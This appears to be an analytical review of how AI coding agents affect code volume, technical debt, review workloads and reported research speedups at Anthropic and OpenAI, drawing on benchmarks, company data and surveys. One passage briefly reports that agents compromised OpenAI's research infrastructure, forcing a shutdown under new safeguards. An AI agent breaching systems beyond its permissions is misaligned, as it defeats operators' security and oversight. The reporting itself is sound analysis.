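CodeHealth would also not reflect problems caused by the sheer volume of code, because it is an average weighted by file size and does not fall merely because code is long. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to the application, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library, and got the second-highest score in the first phase. This participant was an outlier, as the median was 123 added lines for AI users and 166 for people who worked without AI.

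Most AI users in the experiment worked with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. Some handed parts of the task to AI, but Borg and colleagues saw nobody give all of it to an autonomous agent. The result is good evidence that code doesn't become much harder to maintain just because an assistant helped write it, but it is weaker evidence about projects where agents write most of the code.

### Agents that have to live with their own code

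Benchmark designers began to test that case in 2026. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. An agent writes the first version of a program from scratch, then extends its own code to meet a new requirement at each later stage. At each stage, it sees the code but not its earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first stage only requires it to search Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific rules throughout its first version has to rewrite much of the program at the second stage, while one that keeps each language's rules separate can add languages with fairly little work.

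Across 15 models, the agents passed the core tests, which cover explicitly stated requirements, at 64.6% of first stages and 35.5% of final ones. The average cost of a stage rose by a factor of 2.2. No model completed any problem without a mistake. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages.

#### How the benchmark measures decay

Orlanski and colleagues also tracked code quality with two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's total complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. In this calculation, each function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines.

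For example, suppose a program has three simple functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one long function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines. The simple ones weigh 4 × 4 = 16 each and the long one weighs 12 × 6 = 72, so erosion is 72 out of 120, or 60%. If an agent adds a new feature to the long function, raising its complexity to 16 and its length to 49 lines, the function's weight rises to 112 and erosion to 70%. If the agent writes a fourth simple function instead, erosion falls to 53%. Users might notice no difference between the two versions, but the next person to change the long function would.

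Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the runs and verbosity over 75.5%. The next table shows the results for some of the models, with each model's best run:

| Model | Stages with every test passed | Stages with core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 70% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |
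| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 51% | 33% |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |

OpenAI's later models produced much less eroded and less verbose code than its earlier ones, while Anthropic's later Opus models did slightly worse than earlier ones on both measures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the pass rates are probably out of date, but the table gives little basis for guessing whether the decay has also slowed.

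Telling the agents to write clean code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then decayed just as fast as without the instructions. The instructions also raised the cost per stage by 12% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity rose about half as much in projects with committed AI instructions, but if the benchmark is a good guide, such instructions improve the code at the start without slowing its decay.

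#### Late stages and human comparisons

A fall in pass rates over successive stages could mean that bad code causes failure, or only that later requirements are harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give an agent a clean, human-written version of the program at a late stage and see whether it does better than with its own code. SlopCodeBench never does this, because Orlanski and colleagues want each agent to bear the consequences of its early decisions.

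Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded, and it got worse faster. The size of this gap is uncertain. Many of the measure's 137 patterns came from wasteful code that agents had written, so it detects agents' bad habits better than people's. A stage in the benchmark also involves a different amount of work from a step in a real project's history.

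*SWE-Milestone* (2026) reports a similar drop in success. It tested 12 frontier models on sequences of larger tasks, with later work building on earlier work. Scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% in sequence. Some of that drop would happen even if the code stayed easy to change, because an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time and never recovers from a mistake has only a 41% chance of getting four steps right in a row.

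In *SWE-CI* (2026), agents start from an existing codebase and work towards a later version of it over many rounds of changes. The benchmark scores them by whether the program still works after future modifications. This is closer to the meaning of technical debt than a count of long functions, some of which may never cause problems. But an agent that starts from code people designed faces fewer consequences of its own early decisions than one in SlopCodeBench.

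No one reviews the code between rounds in any of these benchmarks, so the scores measure agents working unattended. Code quality would probably decline more slowly with supervision, because a developer who saw a function growing too large could ask the agent to split it up, though the review would take some time.

### Costs that each design counts

| Design | Debugging and clean-up | Reviewers' time | Discarded work | Later maintenance |
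|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed trials | Counts it until the merge | Omits it | Counts rejected drafts, omits abandoned tasks | Omits it |
| METR's merge reviews | Shows whether a fix needs more work, not how much | Leaves it out of the result | Omits it | Omits it |
| *Echoes of AI* | Counts it until the acceptance test passes | Has no review stage | Omits people who gave up | Times one further change, by another person |
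| Benchmarks of repeated extension | Measure the agent's success, and sometimes its cost | Have no review stage | Count failed stages, but not human time | Test several further changes, by the same agent |

The experiments that timed people covered little of the later maintenance, and those that covered the most had no human participants. Only Borg and colleagues timed people maintaining code that someone else had written with AI, and they timed a single change that typically took two to three hours.

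## More code inside companies, and what was finished

The experiments timed one person at a time and mostly left out the colleagues who review the work. Company records include those colleagues and cover years rather than hours. Some also show whether the extra code became finished features.

### A mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its developers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, which shares three authors with the Cursor study, examined what followed. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, and uses logs from Cursor and Claude Code to identify when each developer started using AI.

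This allowed He and colleagues to make a difference-in-differences comparison inside one company. Among the 564 developers with enough activity, they compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among coworkers, 113 of whom never used the tools. Everyone faced the same target, so a reaction that all developers shared, such as splitting work into smaller pull requests, cancels out. The comparison still assumes that adopters did not change their habits for other reasons in the month they started.

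The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure used in the mandate, rose 2.31-fold. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

AI probably caused only part of the increase. The main estimate, which allows for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, implies that developers using AI at April 2026 levels opened 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet started, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

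The developers do not seem to have met the target by submitting smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell how many features the extra code completed.

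They advise reading their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The company was keen on AI, did not cap spending on tools, and had many new repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant. METR's trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in large, mature projects. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That comes to about $19 per pull request, excluding Cursor and staff time.

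### What a flat revert rate rules out

Reverts per developer at the company grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so reverts became a slightly smaller share of the total. If the company had increased its output by merging broken code, that share should have risen. This is good evidence against the idea that AI speeds up writing code but leads to much more rework.

It is weaker evidence about smaller or slower problems. A developer who finds a bug in last week's feature usually patches it and leaves the feature in place. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold, faster than any other kind He and colleagues counted. Given the starting numbers, this implies that fixes rose from about 14% of pull requests to about 20%. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code, or the company could have been clearing its backlog of old bugs. Part of the rise may also come from labelling,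 because the study sorted pull requests mainly by title and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

He and colleagues checked whether developers who merged an AI-written pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The test misses fixes made by anyone other than the original author.

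A change that works but makes the next one harder does not lead to a revert. The study also reports that AI-written pull requests are less likely to be reverts themselves. This shows that people seldom have AI write the pull request that undoes a change, but it does not measure how often they undo changes that AI wrote.

The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85% over the whole period, although He et al. call it essentially flat. In any given month, AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others. But the average developer was opening twice as many pull requests by the end, so the number left unmerged rose from about two a month to between six and seven. Some were probably still open when the data ended. The rest are discarded work, which a revert rate doesn't count, and the study does not measure how many hours went into them.

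### Fewer pull requests with a human reader

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped mostly by using software to review them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

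Given these shares and 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number merged or closed without any human review grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

Human review also slowed down. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered better because fewer of them received written comments. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. These drew about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

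Other data conflict with the last point. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The results may differ because He and colleagues compared changes of equal size by the same person. Their method would miss any extra rounds needed because AI made the changes larger.

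The drop in human review makes the flat revert rate more reassuring in one way, because if less review had let more broken code through, reverts should have risen. But reviewers also ask for clearer names, simpler structure and less repetition. Skipping those changes rarely leads to a revert, yet it adds to technical debt.

### Work records from more than 700 companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard, had data on completed work, which the single-company study lacked. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes de IA* (2026), a press account of their study, describes 300 million work events from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that Chen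 and Stratton dated each company's adoption from direct measures of AI use and activity on GitHub. They used difference-in-differences to compare companies that adopted at different times.

After companies adopted coding agents, the average changes were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed issues and epics | No statistically significant change |
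| Time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

An epic is a group of Jira issues that make up a larger feature. Issues and epics are much closer than lines of code to what a customer receives. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* also reports that issues and epics did not change in size or complexity, so companies do not seem to have put the extra code into bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect on employment.

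A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a change, and neither press account gives the margin of error. If the study could not have detected a 10% rise in completed issues, almost half the growth in pull requests could have reached users without the study detecting it. The comparison also became harder over time, because 95% of the companies had adopted agents by the end, leaving few non-adopters.

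The near-doubling of rejected pull requests is the clearest sign of rework in company data, but the accounts do not give the starting rejection rate, so the amount of added rework is unknown. A rise from 5% to 10% would add a round of corrections to one pull request in 20, while a rise from 30% to 60% would do so for three in 10.

Some of the 35% rise in comments may come from AI tools, which wrote 23% of review comments by March 2026, according to Infobae. If the 35% includes AI comments, and AI tools wrote almost none before, then human comments per pull request rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.77 = 1.04). Change requests from human reviewers are therefore better evidence of extra human work than the number of comments.

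Earlier results looked more favourable. In a post about a preliminary version with 500 companies, Jellyfish wrote that code quality did not seem to be suffering and that pull requests were moving faster. Even then, it reported no significant increase in features shipped. The later analysis separates agents from assistants that complete code as people type, and includes data from months when agents were more widely used. These differences could explain why pull requests now appear to take longer to merge, though companies' review habits may also have changed.

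### From commits to releases

A third study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 individual developers with records of their AI use. It matched AI users with similar developers and compared the two groups before and after the users took up each kind of tool: autocomplete, interactive agents that edit code alongside a developer, and autonomous agents that work alone on an assigned task.

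Autocomplete increased commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. With all three, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (versions that a project publishes for others to use) rose by 30%.

The gap was even wider for lines of code. According to IT Brew, interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. On those figures, the average pull request contained about five times as much code as before, so reviewers had more to read or skip.

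Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Usage data can reveal that nobody uses a feature, even though an issue tracker counts it as finished. However, total usage may depend more on how much time people have for apps than on developers' productivity. Release counts can also mislead, because some teams publish every small change and others save up months of work, so a 30% rise in releases need not mean 30% more software. Two of the three researchers are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, though their finding that most of the gain disappears before release is unlikely to help Copilot's sales.

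The three studies measured different things, but in each one the raw amount of code grew more than the number of pull requests:

| Increase with AI | He and colleagues (one company) | Chen and Stratton (over 700 companies) | Demirer and colleagues (interactive agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 125% | 30% | 741% |
| Pull requests | 77% | 23% | 65% |
| Finished work | Not measured | Issues and epics, no significant change | Releases, 20% |

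The first column uses the study's less conservative model, at April 2026 levels of AI use, because the study reports both lines and pull requests only for that model.

### Delivery stability in the DORA surveys

Surveys also cover whether finished work runs after release. Google's DORA programme questions thousands of practitioners each year, and its measure of delivery stability depends largely on how often a change to a live system fails and needs an urgent fix. Its 2024 report and its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, both linked AI use with lower stability, but only the 2025 report linked it with faster delivery.

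This is consistent with the flat revert rate, because a team can repair a failed release with a patch instead of reverting it. Larger changes are one plausible cause, since they have more ways to go wrong. But the survey relies on respondents' reports about their own teams, and teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as releasing more often or working on newer products. The DORA results are a reason to look for failures in a company's own incident records, but they don't show how many hours teams lost to those failures.

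### Review as the slowest step

Chen and Stratton explain their results by saying that code review has become the bottleneck. In the simplest version of this explanation, reviewers can handle a fixed number of pull requests a week. If they can review 100 and developers start submitting 123, the company still merges 100.

The reported delays do not fit this version. If 23 extra pull requests were left over every week, the backlog would reach about 1,200 after a year and new work would wait roughly 12 weeks. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time to merge rose only from 7.03 days to 10.48. With that change, and a rise from 100 to 123 pull requests a week, the number open at any time would grow from about 100 to about 184. That is a one-time increase of less than a week's work. The averages leave out pull requests that are never merged, but a longer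 wait alone can't explain months without more finished features.

Review more plausibly limits output by taking up working hours. The reviewers are mostly developers, and an afternoon spent reading a colleague's 500 generated lines leaves less time for designing the next feature. When reviewers send work back, its author loses time too. The company can merge 23% more pull requests and still finish no more features if the additional pull requests are corrections, small side jobs or pieces of features awaiting a decision.

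muratbuffalo (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, recasts the economists' model as Amdahl's law. This rule from computing says that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the whole. If coding takes a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). Demirer and colleagues' figures, with commits at 2.8 times and releases at 1.3 times their old level, fit this formula if coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then give a speedup of no more than 1.56.

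Demirer and colleagues instead estimate how easily AI can stand in for human effort. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is high if one can replace the other and zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. They get 0.25, so each is of little use without the other. In a simplified model with two equally important inputs, code (*C*) and human effort on everything else (*H*), an elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, so output is (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

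| Code produced | Other human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.36 |

In this example, going from 2.8 times as much code to an unlimited amount adds 2 points to output, while 10% more human effort on the other steps adds 12 points. The limit is lower than under Amdahl's law because human effort is fixed in the model, while under Amdahl's law developers can move the time they save on coding to other work. The 14% increase in the share of employees who review code suggests that companies can move some of that time.

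Review may not be the slowest step everywhere. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Total activity in its customers' workflows rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, where finished changes go, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. These figures come from a vendor and have no comparison group, but they suggest that some code gets stuck at the automated tests before it needs a reviewer's approval.

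### Finished work that comes later, or that nobody counts

The rival explanation is that the gains are real but do not yet show up in measures of completion. A feature may need dozens of pull requests, and its epic closes only after the last one. Companies also take time to reorganise. At the company with the mandate, adopters' output rose about 12% at first and nearly doubled only after nine months on the tools. Many of the companies Chen and Stratton studied had used agents for less than nine months when the data ended in March 2026, so the 23% rise in pull requests could be the start of a similar climb.

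Definitions could also hide gains. If a team sizes issues by expected effort, a larger feature that has become easier to write can get the same rating as before. Developers may also use agents for work that never gets an issue, such as small internal tools or tests. Jellyfish suggests that some of the saved time goes into more testing, more careful review and paying off technical debt. That benefit would show up later as less maintenance rather than now as more features.

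DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* leaves open whether the drop-off is a lasting limit of software development or a sign that organisations have not yet adapted. If completion is only lagging, the companies that adopted agents first should already be closing more issues, and the rest should follow within a year or so. If human attention is the limit, completed work should rise mainly where companies add reviewers or automate more of the checking.

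The company with the mandate took the second route, and its merged pull requests more than doubled. This suggests that companies can raise the limit on merging, at least for a while. The study did not count completed features, so whether companies finish more is still unknown. It also covers too short a period to show what the code that no person reviewed will cost to maintain.

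## The speedup figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI assistants to other companies, and they report larger gains from using them in their own research than most outside studies have found. Anthropic's main figures are in *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, and OpenAI's main figures for its research staff are in *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026. Neither gives a churn, revert, survival or maintenance rate, so readers have to infer from what each company counted whether a figure accounts for rework and maintenance.

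| Published figure | Costs already inside it | Costs it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 8 times as many merged lines per engineer per day as in 2024 | Time spent on discarded drafts, debugging and reviewing, which leaves less time to merge lines | Later fixes, which add to the count instead of lowering it |
| Anthropic: about 4 times the output, the median estimate of 130 research staff | Whatever each person thought to subtract | Whatever they forgot or could not yet see, such as maintenance |
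| Anthropic: 76% of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeed | Corrections during the session, which stop it from counting as a success | Problems that appear after the session |
| OpenAI: a record number of experiments per active experimenter | Time spent getting an experiment to run | Failed and repeated experiments, which count as output |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | None, because it measures running time and not results | All of them; discarded agent work raises the figure |
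| OpenAI: people intervened in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Shows that people had to step in | How long they spent, and all work on failed tasks |

### Eight times the code and four times the output

The number of lines an Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

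Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines measure quantity and not quality. Automatically generated code may also inflate the figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. If the remaining code, less than 20%, belongs to the same eightfold total, it comes to up to 1.6 times everything a typical engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are unlikely to type more than they used to. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code, and that the method for crediting Claude has gaps. GitClear removes generated files before counting, and a laboratory that does not will record growth that took no extra work.

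The missing churn rate probably matters less than one might expect. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, of which 5 were rewritten or deleted within two weeks, and now merges 800, of which 160 are rewritten or deleted that soon. Churn has risen from 5% to 20%, but the number of surviving lines has still grown from 95 to 640 a day, a factor of 6.7. Bringing the eightfold figure down to 2 or 3 would take an implausible amount of rewriting. The larger uncertainty is how much each surviving line is worth, which a churn rate would not settle.

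The poll was meant to measure value more directly. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude the small extra jobs that inflate a count of tasks.

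Anthropic expects the true figure for March was somewhat lower. It says in a footnote that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the wording of the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. Respondents also had to imagine working without any AI, which some had not done for a long time. One employee quoted in the essay had written no code by hand for about five months.

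The essay also reports large speedups that measure how fast code runs, not how fast people work. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much room for improvement the starting code left, and that they don't represent a real training speedup. The correctness checks don't cover whether another person could maintain the optimised code.

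### What Anthropic claims about quality

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. Its evidence that Claude's code works comes from Claude Code sessions, where the success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and counts one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This measures rework during the session, but not bugs that surface weeks later.

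The evidence that others can build on the code is weaker. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and now think it is roughly equal, though it says there isn't full consensus. It expects Claude's code to be better within the year. The claim about 2025 fits METR's review, in which maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed tests, all written by models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's essay gives no defect counts or maintenance times to support the claim about 2026.

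Even if AI-written code is as good as human-written code, total upkeep grows with the amount of code. If both need one repair per thousand lines, an engineer who goes from merging 1,000 lines a month to 8,000 will create eight later repairs a month instead of one. Claude may do most of those repairs, but someone still has to notice the faults and approve the fixes. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck.

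To ease that bottleneck, Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of them. Bugs that reach production cause some of the most expensive rework, so catching them earlier would have avoided some of that expense. The analysis doesn't include how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. It also provides little evidence about AI-written code, since Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes that its own engineers had missed.

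The essay's best example of reducing later work is a clean-up in April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failed requests from other programs to Anthropic's models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is about 200 fixes a year, or almost one per working day, which is believable for someone repairing unfamiliar code.

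This looks like AI reducing technical debt, and the drop in errors is better evidence of that than any count of lines. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise", so the gain is the value of having fewer errors minus the cost of making the fixes, not four years of saved labour. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours the engineer spent, how many of the fixes later needed fixing, or whether AI assistants had helped create the errors.

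The company that set out to double its pull requests saw a surge in bug fixes, which could have come from new AI-written code or from an old backlog. Anthropic's 800 fixes show that a backlog can account for such a surge.

### OpenAI's counts of experiments and agent time

OpenAI published its figures along with the claim that it now has an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Part of its evidence is that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026, in records that go back to January 2025.

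OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over this period. A team that gets twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without anyone working faster. A count of experiments also gives wasted runs the same weight as useful ones. If an agent gets a setting wrong and the researcher has to repeat the run, the count goes up by two. Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of configuration error.

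August was also an unusual month. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system and later restored it under restrictions. Until August 6, most of the computing time spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) with its newest class of models went to testing the new safeguards. If the experiment count includes these runs, some of the summer's activity was repair work after a security failure.

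The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays shows heavy use of agents, but it can't be converted into a speedup. OpenAI divides the total hours that all agents in the research organisation ran by the hours of human labour, taking a workday as eight hours. The ratio was below 1 until June 2026. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours has used three agent-workdays, whether the agents finished the job or spent the time on an approach that could not work. The 3.1 figure also appears in OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, under the claim that better models make more work worth doing.

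Heavy use is also expensive. By mid-August the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 20 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,000 a month, about 14 times what the company with the mandate paid for Claude Code per developer at its peak. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but no published speedup figure is net of those costs.

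The intervention figure is more informative about rework. An AI classifier sorted researchers' tasks by how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be one sentence of clarification or an afternoon of debugging, and OpenAI doesn't say which was more common.

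The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 80%. If researchers often give up on a session without saying so and start again, many abandoned attempts will be in the unclear group, and the reported rate will be too high. OpenAI does not say how many tasks were unclear.

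None of these figures include the time that support staff save by handling fewer failed runs for other people. OpenAI says that coding agents are good at troubleshooting its research systems, and that fewer people now bring their problems to colleagues. Posts in a main internal help channel have fallen, attendance at several teams' office hours has declined, and one team has stopped holding them. The evidence is partly anecdotal, but this saving is a reduction in rework, which a count of experiments per researcher would not measure.

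### Whether progress itself has doubled

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research institute. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the work and at least collaborates on more than 90%. According to Anthropic's post on the index, the leading share was under 1% in February, and the company's own models made the ratings.

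Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Because the definition allows corrections, a task that a person redirected three times can count the same as one Claude got right the first time. The index measures who did the work, but not how much time the company saved or how much work it redid.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, sets a stricter test. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. The test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute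 or other inputs.

This test reflects far more of the losses from rework than the other figures do, because better models come at the end of the whole process. If researchers write eight times as much code and discard half of it, or lose weeks to a faulty training run, the next model arrives later or is less capable. The test still leaves out technical debt that has not yet slowed anyone down and does not subtract the money spent on agents.

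A system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic reports that its internal measures show no lasting doubling of its development speed that it can attribute to AI, and that the model is still far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in that card and about 1.7 in a card for one of its Haiku models.

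Six weeks later, METR published the result of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

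The two documents could agree, because "most" of the extra speed can mean anything from just over half to nearly all of it. The extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate, so AI's contribution would be a speedup of between 1.45 and 1.9, which is still short of 2. METR also had data on models that finished training as late as October. But Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the investigation, reads its report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, since the policy asks only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

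In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. Rework doesn't necessarily explain the gap between this estimate and the 1.9-fold gain in the pace of progress. Users may have overestimated their gains, and limited compute explains part of the gap, because a researcher who works 12 times as fast doesn't get 12 times as many chips. Review and other steps that still depend on people will account for some of it too. Self-reported speedups are therefore a poor guide to the pace of the whole organisation.

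Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to thezvi, the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, where one would expect to read about review and rework. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. In his statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

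### More code and fewer comments in open-source AI projects

Similar work in open-source AI projects can be studied without a company's permission. Bodkin and colleagues analysed merged pull requests from 224 organisations with more than 2,000 repositories, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, they found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests, which they regard as a minimum. They set aside 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, most likely with automation.

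The median regular contributor to open-source AI projects submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much. Among those with evidence of AI use, the increase was 202%. Anthropic's eightfold rise covers roughly the same period and also counts lines per person, so its engineers' code output seems to have grown far more than is typical in open-source AI projects. However, the two groups differ in many ways, and the open-source figure includes only contributors who were active in all four quarters.

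Reviewers did not keep up with the extra code. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests than reviewers had written on pull requests in early 2024, and 54% fewer on pull requests with no detected AI use. The share of pull requests with no detected AI use that got any human review held steady at about 80%. The share was typically about 8 points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but that gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally.

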